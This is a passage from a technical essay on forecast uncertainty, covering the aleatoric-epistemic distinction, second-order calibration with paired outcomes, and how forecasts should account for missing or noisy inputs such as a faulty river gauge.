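Even the fair coin's uncertainty may not be aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. The paper concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that more examples of the same kind can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring an additional feature of each case can. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the line between the two kinds "a modeling decision about where to stop refining" and recognises a third kind, uncertainty about whether the model has the right variables and categories.

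In the flood example, that decision changes how much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. On days when the gauge has failed, the gauge-aware model gives a 30% chance of a flood. This is the true probability given the inputs that arrived, so the total uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 is all aleatoric. But if a working gauge would have been as informative on those days as on other days, it would have signalled danger on a quarter of them, with a 90% chance of a flood, and no danger on the rest, with a 10% chance. Measured against the probability given that missing reading, 0.12 of the uncertainty is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric.

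If we define epistemic uncertainty relative to the inputs the model received, a model that handles a broken gauge perfectly has none on the days when the gauge is broken. Its epistemic uncertainty therefore wouldn't warn us about the missing data.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the distinction is too simple for machine learning. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These can differ. For example, a model that can draw only straight lines will stay uncertain about a curved pattern however much data it gets, even if the pattern contains no randomness. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty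 as the loss the forecaster expects from its best available action, and the reducible part as how much that expected loss would fall with more data.

The usual estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments on two tasks: recognising inputs unlike the training data, which should call for epistemic estimates, and predicting how much human annotators disagree, which should call for aleatoric ones. On each task, the two types of estimate did about equally well.

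The two-coin example still holds despite these objections, because its description specifies the possible values of q. But the objections show that a report of "low epistemic uncertainty" is incomplete on its own. A reader also needs to know which inputs the report takes as given, and whether the uncertainty is supposed to shrink with more cases, more measurements or a better model.

Some researchers prefer to represent ignorance by a set of probabilities without weights. For the biased coin, this would be the range from 10% to 90%. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a thesis about enabling models to "know when they do not know", presents a neural network that produces such sets and measures epistemic uncertainty by their width. The quoted phrase here means that the set gets wider. The width may still be wrong for the case at hand, and this is as hard to check for a set as for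 a weighted spread.

### The weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes drew the same contrast using urns instead of coins. We know that one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but we don't know the proportions in the other. He gave drawing a white ball a probability of one half in both cases, but thought the argument for this figure had more weight in the first. For Keynes, new evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability. He was unsure how much weight should matter in practice.

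Karl Popper turned the same contrast into an objection in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of one half. They then learn that the penny has landed heads in almost exactly half of an enormous number of tosses. This is excellent evidence about the penny, but their probability of heads on the next toss is still one half. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence and concluded that a single probability can't express how strongly evidence supports a belief.

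Brian Skyrms's work on resilience in the late 1970s suggests an answer. A probability is resilient if learning further facts of some specified kind would change it little. Before the long run of tosses, ten heads in a row might have changed the forecast for the penny a great deal, but afterwards they would hardly change it. James Joyce's *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) develops this idea by distinguishing the balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favours one side, from its weight. The probability of heads reflects the balance, while greater weight makes the person's beliefs about the penny's objective chance of landing heads more concentrated and more stable. So the ideal evidence changes those beliefs even though it doesn't change the forecast for the next toss.

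Weight therefore affects how far the next observation should move the forecast. After one head from the biased coin, the chance that it is the heads-heavy kind rises from 50% to 90%, and the forecast for the next toss becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The forecast for the fair coin stays at 0.50. The two Beta distributions introduced earlier differ in the same way. Both give an event a 60% chance, but after the event happens once, the forecast rises to 61% under Beta(30, 20) and 67% under Beta(3, 2).

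Uncertainty about the probability doesn't change the expected value of one bet made now. A ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads has an expected value of 50p with either coin, and any other payoff that depends only on the next toss also has the same expected value with both. Many people would still rather bet on the fair coin. Daniel Ellsberg made this kind of preference famous in 1961, but standard expected utility theory gives no reason for it.

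The coins do differ if the bettor can watch a toss first or has to bet many times. Suppose someone watches one toss, then chooses a side and bets £1 at even odds. With the fair coin, the toss is useless and the average gain is zero. With the biased coin, betting on the same side again wins 82% of the time, for an average gain of 64p. Now suppose someone must bet £1 on heads a hundred times in a row. The fair coin will almost certainly land heads between 35 and 65 times, so the risk is modest. The biased coin will probably land heads about 90 times or about 10 times, so the result is a large win or a large loss.

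More evidence can make a spread wider, so the width of a spread is not a reliable measure of how much evidence a forecaster has. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a coin is fair and gives a 5% chance that it came from the machine. Five heads in a row would reduce that 95% to about 67% and raise the standard deviation of their belief about q from 9 percentage points to 19. A narrow spread shows that the forecaster has settled on a figure, but not necessarily because it has a lot of evidence.

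### Why one outcome per case is not enough

Suppose one bag contains thousands of fair coins and another contains thousands of coins from the machine. If someone tosses every coin once, about half the coins in each bag will land heads, and there is no other pattern to find, however many coins the bags contain. A forecaster that sees only one toss of each coin therefore can't tell which bag the coins came from.

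*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. For each X-ray in a set, a model forecasts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scans may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. In both cases the forecast is perfectly calibrated, and records with one label per scan look the same.

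Many systems nevertheless train on single outcomes and report second-order forecasts. Their developers hope that a suitable loss function will lead the system to report the right spread, as the Brier score leads a forecaster to report the right probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss function can do this.

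The core of the argument is short. Let R be the spread that the forecaster reports, and let L(R, 1) and L(R, 0) be its loss if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the true probability were q, the expected loss would be q·L(R, 1) + (1 − q)·L(R, 0). The forecaster doesn't know q, so it averages over its own beliefs about q, which have mean m. The result is

expected loss = m·L(R, 1) + (1 − m)·L(R, 0).

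This formula depends on the forecaster's beliefs only through their mean. The mean is 0.5 for both coins, so any given report has the same expected loss for either coin. If a loss made "certainly 50%" the single best report for the fair coin, that would also be the single best report for the biased coin, and the forecaster would have to hide its uncertainty about the probability to minimize its expected loss. A strictly proper loss requires the honest report to have a lower expected loss than every other report, so no loss of this kind can be strictly proper.

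The paper also includes a stronger theorem, which states that an honest report cannot even tie for best under a broad class of losses. This seems too strong as worded. The ordinary Brier score, applied to the mean of the reported spread, appears to meet the theorem's conditions, and under it no report has a better expected score than the honest one. But every other spread with the same mean does equally well, so the forecaster has no reason to report the honest spread in particular, and this weaker conclusion is the one that matters in practice.

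Designers of second-order losses typically add a penalty that pulls the reported spread towards a very wide one, so that it doesn't become too narrow. The strength they choose for the penalty partly determines how uncertain the trained system appears. Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, which means starting from a prior belief about the possible probabilities. That prior then influences how much uncertainty the forecaster reports. Another option is to train on something besides outcomes. For example, Dai and colleagues trained a small model to attach spreads to a language model's forecasts, and they also gave it data on how human forecasts varied.

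### Predicting pairs

A second toss of each coin makes a big difference. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to predict two independent outcomes of the same case. For two tosses of each coin, the probabilities are:

| Two tosses of one coin | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

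The figure of 0.41 is the average of 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.1² = 0.01. If the two tosses of the biased coin were unrelated, two heads would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between 0.41 and 0.25 is the covariance of the tosses, 0.16, which is also the variance of the unknown probability q. This is no coincidence. Once q is fixed, the tosses are independent, so the chance of two heads is the average of q². Subtracting the square of the average of q leaves

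average of q² − (average of q)² = variance of q,

by the definition of variance. A forecaster that correctly predicts pairs has therefore, in effect, stated its epistemic uncertainty.

The title of Johnson and colleagues' paper comes from letting the model see one answer while it predicts the other, like a student peeking at a neighbour's paper. Peeking doesn't help with the fair coin, where the forecast stays at 50%, but with the biased coin, seeing one head raises the forecast to 82%. Multiplying this increase of 0.32 by the original 0.5 gives the covariance of 0.16 again. So the covariance measures how far the next observation should move the forecast, which depends on the weight of evidence.

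Johnson and colleagues call a forecaster second-order calibrated if it gives both the average and the variance of the true probabilities in each group of cases that it doesn't distinguish. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of independent outcomes for the same case. A forecaster can therefore learn the variance by minimizing an ordinary strictly proper loss on pairs, which Bengs and colleagues showed to be impossible with single outcomes. Pairs make this possible because, if q is the true probability for a case, the expected loss on a pair depends on the average of q² as well as the average of q.

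Pairs of outcomes identify the variance of q but not the full shape of its distribution. For example, a coin with a 32% chance of being two-headed, a 32% chance of being two-tailed and a 36% chance of being fair has a q with the same mean and variance as the biased coin's. The two coins therefore give the same probabilities for two tosses and, in this case, for three. Their predictions first differ at four tosses, where the chance of four heads is 34% for this coin and 33% for the biased one.

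A small variance can also leave a wide range of possible true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues show that among coins given 50% with a variance of at most ε, at least 95% have a true probability within √(ε/0.05) of 50%. A variance of 0.001 means a standard deviation of about 3 points, yet the guaranteed range is 14 points either way. The range is this wide because it covers any distribution of true probabilities with that variance. The guarantee holds only if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can use a separate set of paired cases to correct a miscalibrated model's variances and still obtain valid ranges.

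Johnson and colleagues tested their method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models predicted the share of people who would choose each label, so the researchers could compare the reported variance with the actual squared error. They then retrained the models on a harder version of the task, with extra classes and the middle of each image scrambled.

| Method | Original task: reported variance | Original task: actual squared error | Harder task: reported variance | Harder task: actual squared error |
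|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP, a network with a built-in variance estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance didn't change because its eight networks made similar errors and their predictions agreed. Evidential deep learning, which uses a second-order loss of the kind Bengs and colleagues criticise, reported about an eighth of its actual error on the original task and an even smaller fraction on the harder one. Training on pairs brought the average reported variance close to the average squared error on both tasks. Close averages could still hide overestimates and underestimates that cancel, but the pair-trained network also had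 the lowest error when the researchers compared variance with squared error group by group.

This is good evidence that the method works where pairs are plentiful, though the "true probability" here is only the share of people who choose a label. In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of pi, and the method again gave a score for how far to trust each statement. The share of false statements was generally a little below the limit implied by the score. But some scores exceeded 1, which can't happen with a calibrated model, and a few reached about 10,000. The very large scores tended to come from malformed statements, for which the model's predictions of pairs were badly wrong.

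### Higher-order calibration

With more than two outcomes per case, a forecaster can learn more about the shape of the spread. Ahdritz and colleagues call a forecaster higher-order calibrated if its whole predicted spread matches the actual distribution of true probabilities among the cases that receive that prediction. Researchers can test an approximation to higher-order calibration using k independent outcomes per case. When k is 1, the approximation is ordinary calibration, and as k grows, its gap from higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If we measure uncertainty by variance, as for the coins, two outcomes per case are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

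The guarantee applies only to group averages. If a forecaster is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the average aleatoric uncertainty over all cases with the same prediction, but any one case may differ. A forecaster can therefore achieve higher-order calibration with the same trick that works for ordinary calibration. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of fair coins and machine-made coins. A forecaster could say of every coin that heads has a 50% chance and that the true probability has a variance of 0.08. Both figures are correct for the bag as a whole, so the forecaster is second-order calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which coins are worth tossing again.

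Checking second-order calibration also takes data. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues worked out how much in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (May 2026). Without some form of smoothing or grouping, the error of the estimate may not shrink at all as the data grow, in the worst case. One difficulty is that a model may give every case a slightly different forecast, which leaves no cases with the same forecast to average. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the reported mean and variance, which blurs neighbouring forecasts together. With n pairs, the error of their estimate then falls roughly as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do better than 1/√n in this setting.

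The rate is no worse than for ordinary calibration, so the main extra difficulty is getting pairs at all. Ciosek and colleagues note that sorting forecasts into a fixed number of groups also gives a rate of 1/√n. Their method improves on a grid that gets finer as data accumulate, where halving the error takes about 16 times as many pairs. The guarantee covers the forecaster with the noise added, which is the version they intend people to use. Their method can also correct this forecaster, using a second-order version of the Platt scaling described earlier that adjusts the variance as well as the mean.

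### Events that happen once

A radiologist can ask a second doctor to label the same X-ray, but a forecaster can't rerun the same day on a river to get a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem in medicine, where a health outcome happens once per patient, and call it a limitation inherent to the task. Nearly all forecasting has the same limitation. An election, a flood or a month of hospital admissions gives one outcome, and that outcome is the only evidence of what its true probability was.

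Running the forecasting model again doesn't supply another real outcome. Fifty ensemble members from a weather model, or fifty answers from a language model, are all draws from the model, so their variation shows only how the model behaves. To learn how far the model's probability is from the true one, the forecaster needs to observe another outcome from the river under the same conditions.

Grouping similar cases, such as all days with the same forecast, and treating them as repetitions is enough to check ordinary calibration, but not epistemic uncertainty. If you draw two different coins at random from the bag of machine-made coins and toss each once, both land heads 25% of the time, just as two fair coins would. The covariance of 0.16 appeared because both tosses had the same unknown q, which two separate coins don't share. Pairs of similar days have the same problem, unless the days share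 whatever the forecaster doesn't know about.

Grouping can still reveal part of the ignorance if someone finds a feature that divides the cases. The recalibrated gauge-blind flood model gives 78% after every danger signal. Splitting those 250 days by the gauge's status flag shows that floods followed on 90% of the 200 days when the gauge worked and on 30% of the 50 days when it had failed. The variance of the true probability around 78% is therefore at least

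0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.058,

which is a standard deviation of 24 points. The model's 14% forecasts hide less variation, with a standard deviation of at least 8 points.

These are lower limits, because some further feature, such as soil moisture, might divide the days again and reveal more variation. We can't rule this out from the record of outcomes. Johnson and colleagues likewise note that the error from lumping different cases together can be bounded from below but is difficult to bound from above. Someone who finds the right feature can therefore use a one-off forecaster's record to prove that a narrow spread was too narrow, but proving that the spread was wide enough requires further assumptions.

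### Epistemic calibration

A recent proposal appears to avoid the need for pairs. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, defines epistemic calibration for forecasters that report a spread. Among all the cases in which the forecaster reports a particular spread S, the event should happen with a frequency equal to the mean of S:

P(Y = 1 | reported spread = S) = mean of S.

This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups together all forecasts with the same mean, whatever their spread. Suppose a flood forecaster's reports always have a mean of 30%, with a narrow spread on half the days and a wide one on the rest. If floods follow on 10% of the narrow days and 50% of the wide ones, the forecaster is calibrated overall but fails Hoarau's condition on both kinds of day.

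Hoarau proves that if a forecaster is epistemically calibrated, its spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean carries. This is a reasonable property to want, though he presents it as an impossibility theorem. If, among days with the same mean, floods were more common when the spread was wide, the forecaster should have raised its mean on those days. The theorem also fits our finding that weight makes no difference to a single bet.

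Epistemic calibration does not test the size of a forecaster's spread. Hoarau implies that it does, by saying that an epistemically calibrated forecaster's reported uncertainty must match the actual error of the individual forecasts in its spread. Suppose the constant flood forecaster adds a spread to its usual 30%, putting either all its weight on 30%, or half on 0% and half on 60%. Both spreads have a mean of 30%, and floods follow on 30% of days, so the forecaster is epistemically calibrated with either. It would still be calibrated if it chose between them at random each morning.

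The algebra shows why. Hoarau restates the condition as a requirement that the average squared gap between the event's frequency f and the probabilities in the spread should equal the spread's variance V. But if the spread has mean m, that average squared gap is always

(f − m)² + V.

Setting the average squared gap equal to V cancels the variance, whatever its size, and leaves (f − m)² = 0, so f equals m. For example, if the constant forecaster puts half its weight on 0% and half on 60%, it reports a variance of 0.09, and the average squared gap from the flood frequency is also 0.09. The two would match for any spread with a mean of 30%, so the match doesn't show that the reported variance is right.

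Hoarau's results should be read with this in mind. He measured the average departure from the condition on ten tasks of telling one class of photograph from the rest. DropConnect, which switches off random connections in a network to create variety, scored 0.00 on all ten. Three other neural-network methods, including deep ensembles, scored 0.00 or 0.01. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worse, at 0.03 to 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression scored 0.00 on nine tasks but 0.24 on recognising trucks. Hoarau attributes the truck result to the method's reliance on straight-line boundaries, but a single failed run seems at least as likely an explanation, since the method did well on the other nine tasks.

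A low score shows that the mean is well calibrated within groups of similar spreads. High scores are harder to interpret, because the estimate depends on sorting cases into groups and averaging within them. On images of handwritten digits, a likelihood-based method that Hoarau includes for illustration was right at least 99% of the time and had an ordinary calibration error of about 0.01, but its epistemic calibration error was 0.14. Forecasts that accurate can't have an average squared gap of 0.14 between mean and frequency. The error is probably this high because averaging within a group smooths out the scatter of the individual forecasts on one side of the comparison but doesn't change the reported variance on the other. The same effect may explain some of the random forests' poor results.

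A forecaster can be epistemically calibrated even if it gets the spreads for the two kinds of coin the wrong way round. Suppose it reports that the fair coins certainly have either a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, and that the machine-made coins are certainly fair. Both reports have a mean of 50%, and both kinds of coin land heads half the time, so the forecaster meets the condition. Tossing each coin twice would reveal the error, because the coins it reports as fair would land heads twice 41% of the time, rather than the 25% expected of fair coins.

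## How stated uncertainty can depend on data quality

If an event happens only once, its outcome can't show how uncertain a forecaster should have been. But part of the uncertainty comes from errors in the inputs, and engineers can often measure the size of those errors in advance. A model that receives this information can include the effect of the errors in the uncertainty it reports.

### Updating on a gauge reading

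A model forecasts that a river will stand at 3.0 metres at noon, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. At noon, a gauge reads 4.0 metres. Water reaches the nearest houses when the level passes 3.5 metres, so whether it has reached them depends on which figure is closer to the true level.

If both errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, the best estimate is an average that weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The forecast's precision is 1/0.5² = 4. If the gauge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the gauge's precision is 1/0.2² = 25, and the updated estimate is

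(4 × 3.0 + 25 × 4.0) / (4 + 25) = 3.86 metres.

The precisions add up to 29, so the new standard deviation is 1/√29, or 0.19 metres. A gauge with an error of 1.0 metre has a precision of only 1, so the same formula gives an estimate of (4 × 3.0 + 1 × 4.0)/5 = 3.2 metres.

| Gauge reading | Gauge error | Estimated level | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 3.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 16% |
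| 4.0 m | 0.2 m | 3.86 m | 0.19 m | 97% |
| 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 3.2 m | 0.45 m | 25% |

The poor gauge widens the uncertainty and moves the estimate back towards the original forecast. A program that only doubled the width when the gauge was poor would keep the estimate at 3.86 metres and give a flood chance of 83% instead of the correct 25%.

All of this depends on the error figure entered for the gauge. Suppose an engineer enters 0.2 metres from the manufacturer's data sheet, but debris around the sensor has raised the true error to 1.0 metres. The model still gives 97%. Its standard deviation of 0.19 metres depends only on the two error figures and would be the same whatever the gauge read, so this calculation can't expose the mistake. Over many such days, the model's estimates would miss by about 0.86 metres, compared with the 0.19 it reports, and its 90% intervals would contain the true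 level only 28% of the time. The model would do better to ignore the gauge, since the original forecast misses by only 0.5 metres.

### Inputs that don't arrive

In the flood record, when the gauge is working, the chance of a flood is 90% if it signals danger and 10% if it doesn't. When the gauge fails, a model that needs a signal must use a substitute, and the simplest choice is the most common signal, "no danger". The model then forecasts a 10% chance of a flood on days when floods happen 30% of the time.

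Multiple imputation fills in the missing reading many times, drawing values in proportion to how often they occur. It then runs the model on each completed set of inputs and averages the forecasts. Here a quarter of the draws are "danger", so the average is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, which is correct. The variance of the forecasts across the draws is 0.12, which matches the earlier figure for the uncertainty due to the missing reading.

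Pian, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Tackling Incomplete Data in Air Quality Prediction* that most methods for filling in missing data in their field produce only one value for each gap, so the forecast doesn't reflect the uncertainty about that value. On a grid of 500-metre squares, about 26% of hourly pollution readings can be missing, and up to 95% of five-minute readings. Several different pollution maps can fit the readings that remain. Pian and colleagues train one network to go directly from incomplete data to a forecast with prediction intervals. They report smaller errors and narrower intervals than five rival methods, though narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true value at the stated rate.

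The alternative to filling gaps is an indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a reading is missing and 0 otherwise. A model with an indicator can learn from past gauge failures that floods follow 30% of them. It can also learn that a failure is itself a sign of flooding, as it was when the Guadalupe flooded the gauge at Hunt. Filling the gap with draws based on days when the gauge worked would not reflect this.

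But how well an indicator works depends on the failures in the training data. If flat batteries caused every past failure, the model will learn that failures are harmless and will be wrong when a flood causes one. Pian and colleagues add that networks built on such indicators cope badly with long gaps and usually give a single figure with no estimate of its uncertainty. Neither method helps if the system keeps receiving an old reading from a broken gauge, because the data then show no gap.

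### Inputs that arrive with noise

The river update assumes a simple formula for the forecast. *DnNP* (2026) extends the idea to neural processes. These are networks trained on many small, related datasets so that they can make predictions from a few points in a new one. Ordinary neural processes treat their inputs as exact. The new version adds a network that proposes plausible true values for each noisy input, then averages the forecasts over those values. When the errors follow bell curves, the ideal proposals come from the same precision-weighted formula as the river estimate.

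The variance of the best forecast is then

ordinary variance of the outcome + variance of the prediction across the plausible true inputs.

For small errors, the second term is roughly the variance of the input multiplied by the square of the slope, which is how fast the prediction changes with the input. If the level at a town rises 2 metres for every metre at the gauge, an uncertainty of 0.19 metres at the gauge becomes 0.37 metres at the town. If the town's level hardly depends on the gauge, gauge errors add little uncertainty to the forecast. The forecast therefore widens where the bad input affects the prediction, whereas a fixed penalty for poor data would widen it by the same amount everywhere.

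*DnNP* includes experiments on particle pollution measured by 34 sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts. The noise levels come from the manufacturer's stated accuracy, ±0.2°C for temperature and ±1.8% for relative humidity. With location and humidity as inputs, the typical error fell 30%, from 0.457 to 0.320 on the paper's scale, and a score that also rewards accurate uncertainty estimates improved by more. On air pressure in California, errors fell in all three tests, but the second score was tied in one.

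A 30% gain is surprisingly large for such accurate instruments, especially because the network's corrections to the inputs were small even compared with the stated noise. Some of the gain may come from training on slightly varied inputs, which often helps networks regardless of data quality. The paper also proves that a model that treats noisy inputs as exact can't match the best forecast, but the proof covers only models with a fixed output variance. A model that learns its variance could come closer to the best forecast.

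In a simulated test, the method tolerated a wrong noise level fairly well. With noise levels from half to twice the true value, the typical error stayed between 0.363 and 0.406, compared with 0.373 for the correct value. The noise level in the river example is wrong by a factor of five, well outside the tested range, and a broken sensor can easily be worse. The paper leaves noise shared between readings to future work.

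### Learning the size of the errors

Even if nobody knows how accurate the inputs are, past forecasts show how wrong a model was in different conditions. A network can learn a variance for each case by minimizing

(error)² / (2 × variance) + ½ log(variance),

averaged over past cases. A variance that is too small makes the first term large, and one that is too big makes the second term large. The average is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error for cases with those inputs, so the network learns which inputs lead to large errors without anyone labelling data as good or bad.

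Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, add this kind of uncertainty to an already trained model. They use a second network, which takes the original input and the first model's output and produces the variance. They tested it on a model that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five separately trained models.

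The order reversed when Bramlage and Curio flipped the photographs left to right. Mirror images of rooms keep the original colours and textures, but the depth model makes larger errors on them, and their network underestimated those errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's uncertainty scored 0.79 at separating flipped from ordinary photographs, while the ensemble's scored 0.97. Training the network with blurred and recoloured photographs helped a lot. The learned variance covers the problems in its training examples and may not extend to others.

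*CondUQ* (Wang, Wang and Zhan, 2026) uses a related method that sorts cases into groups by a quality index. It trains a network to assign the index using only conditions that can be observed before the right answer is known. The training encourages each group's errors to follow a bell curve. The method then measures the mean and spread of each group's errors on separate data and assigns each new case its group's error distribution.

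The paper's clearest example uses GPS distance measurements, which become less accurate when a satellite's signal bounces off the ground or a building. The network received each satellite's height in the sky and signal strength, and it sorted a million measurements into six groups. The groups with large errors had mostly low satellites and weak signals, as engineers would expect, although nobody had given the network that rule. A single bell curve for all the measurements overstated the spread of the errors in four groups and understated it in the two worst.

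Wang and colleagues also tested a model that predicts how an object will turn when pushed. For predictions five steps ahead, the standard deviation of the error ranged from about 6 degrees in the best group to 99 degrees in the worst. If the object's direction were random, it would be about 104 degrees, so the predictions in the worst group are nearly worthless, and the index is a good warning of this.

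The errors in that worst group still didn't follow a bell curve, so the method describes errors least well where they are largest. It also covers only the conditions in its data, and Wang and colleagues say they leave unfamiliar conditions for later work. They split the GPS measurements at random, so the training and calibration data come from the same stations in the same month. This is a sound test of how well the method sorts familiar cases, but it gives little evidence of how well it would work in a new city.

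### Ensembles that start from different estimates

Weather centres face the same problem as in the river example, but with millions of readings at once. They estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining a recent forecast with new observations, weighting each according to its expected error. This estimate is called an analysis. To represent the errors in the analysis, a centre can repeat the calculation with slightly altered inputs and start one ensemble member from each result.

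In the river example, each member would start with its own forecast level, scattered around 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its own gauge reading, scattered around 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2. Applying the weights 4 and 25 to every pair gives levels with a standard deviation of 0.19 metres, the same as the formula gave. If the gauge readings had a standard deviation of 1.0 metres, the result would be 0.45 instead, and with no reading it would stay at 0.5. Poor observations therefore make the ensemble's starting levels more spread out, and the simulation shows whether that day's weather increases or reduces the differences between members. The method also works where no simple formula exists.

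But the scatter in the readings still depends on how much error the centre assumes they have. If that assumed error is too small, the members can agree closely and all be wrong. Some centres also add disturbances chosen because they grow quickly, so the spread partly reflects how unstable the atmosphere is as well as how good the observations are.

### A language model that grades its sources

A language model used as a forecaster mostly reads text, which comes with no data sheet stating its error, so the model has to judge each source's reliability from the text itself. Murphy's forecasting system prompts a language model to keep a record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model updates the record after each search and uses the open questions to choose the next search.

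In one of Murphy's examples, a model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model raised its probability to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and kept it there through several inconclusive searches. In its final step, it concluded that the site used fixed map images that take years to update and submitted 28%. The site didn't change the name. Four other runs on the same question missed the point about the maps, and the five forecasts averaged 57%.

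The record improved the forecasts of two Gemini models by 3.0 and 2.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but it didn't help GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why it helped. The design doesn't force the probability towards the base rate when the sources are poor. The model submits only the probability, so the confidence level can influence the forecast only as text the model rereads later.

Murphy also tried two explicit ways to discount weak evidence. The first pulls the average forecast towards 50% when separate runs disagree, but when he tuned the strength of the pull on past questions, the best setting was no pull. In the second, a model rates how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The system multiplies the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings by a factor α before updating the odds. With an α of 1, the evidence counts at full strength,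 and a smaller α has a similar effect to a larger gauge error.

The best α was 0.35 or lower in every version, so taking the ratings at face value would have made the forecasts far too extreme. Even the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the system's ordinary updates. Murphy tested the method on only 80 questions, the same ones used to choose α. A single α also treats a rumour and an official notice alike unless their ratings already differ.

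α is probably this low partly because search results repeat one another. Suppose 25 independent observers each estimate the river's level with an error of 1.0 metre, and their estimates average 4.0 metres. Averaging reduces the error to 0.2 metres, so a 97% chance of a flood is justified. If 25 websites copy one observer's estimate, the error is still 1.0 metre and the chance should be 25%. To give the right probability, a language model has to detect that the websites share a source, which it can't learn to do by grading each one separately.

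### Where the quality signal comes from

A model can get information about the quality of its data from metadata supplied by people or equipment, from inconsistencies in the data, or from how far the inputs are from those in its training data.

Metadata include status flags, accuracy figures, timestamps and the strength of a satellite signal. They can reveal a bad reading even when it looks normal. The gauge-aware flood model handles a broken gauge only because a status flag marks which days to treat differently. But metadata can be wrong too. The accuracy figure on a data sheet applies only to a healthy instrument, and a timestamp won't reveal a stale reading if it records when the message arrived rather than when the gauge took the measurement.

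Inconsistencies between data and forecasts can reveal errors that the metadata don't record. In the river example, the gauge and the forecast differ by 1 metre. With a forecast error of 0.5 metres and a gauge error of 0.2 metres, the gap should have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 metres. If the gauge is faulty and its error is 1.0 metre, this rises to 1.12 metres, which makes a 1-metre gap about 1.8 times as probable. If 5% of gauges are faulty, the gap raises the probability that this one is faulty to 9% and lowers the forecast probability of a flood from 97% to 91%. One day's gap has only a small effect, but ten days of gaps typical of a faulty gauge would be about 10,000 times as probable with a faulty gauge as with a working one, provided the errors on different days are unrelated.

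An inconsistency doesn't show whether the forecast or the gauge is wrong. The same gaps would appear if the forecast had an error of 1.1 metres and the gauge 0.2, instead of 0.5 and 1.0, because 1.1² + 0.2² and 0.5² + 1.0² both equal 1.25. If the forecast is wrong, the model should rely on the gauge and give a 99% chance of flooding, but if the gauge is wrong, it should rely more on the forecast and give 25%. A second gauge nearby would help to identify the source of the error, unless both gauges have the same fault.

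Distance from the training data is useful for inputs unlike any the model has seen, such as a river level of minus 40 metres. Bramlage and Curio show mathematically that their second network could learn a variance that grows as the first model's output moves away from familiar outputs. Although the network can represent this variance, it still needs suitable examples to learn it, as the flipped photographs showed.

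The method uses distance to measure how unusual a reading is, so it fails when an input is wrong but looks normal. If a river reaches 4.0 metres every month, a reading of 4.0 is ordinary even when the true level is 3.0. The stale signals in the flood record show "danger" exactly as often as the working ones, so the method can't distinguish between them.

It also gives false alarms about the gauge, because an accurate reading during a record flood lies far from the training data. Wider uncertainty may well be right in that case, since the model has never forecast such a flood, but the reading itself is fully reliable.

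### One statement or two

A forecaster that finds out its data are poor should at least change the probability, whether or not it also describes the problem separately. If it reports "97%, but the gauge may be faulty", the reader has to work out how far to lower the 97%. To get to 25%, they would need to know the original forecast and its error, and the report includes neither.

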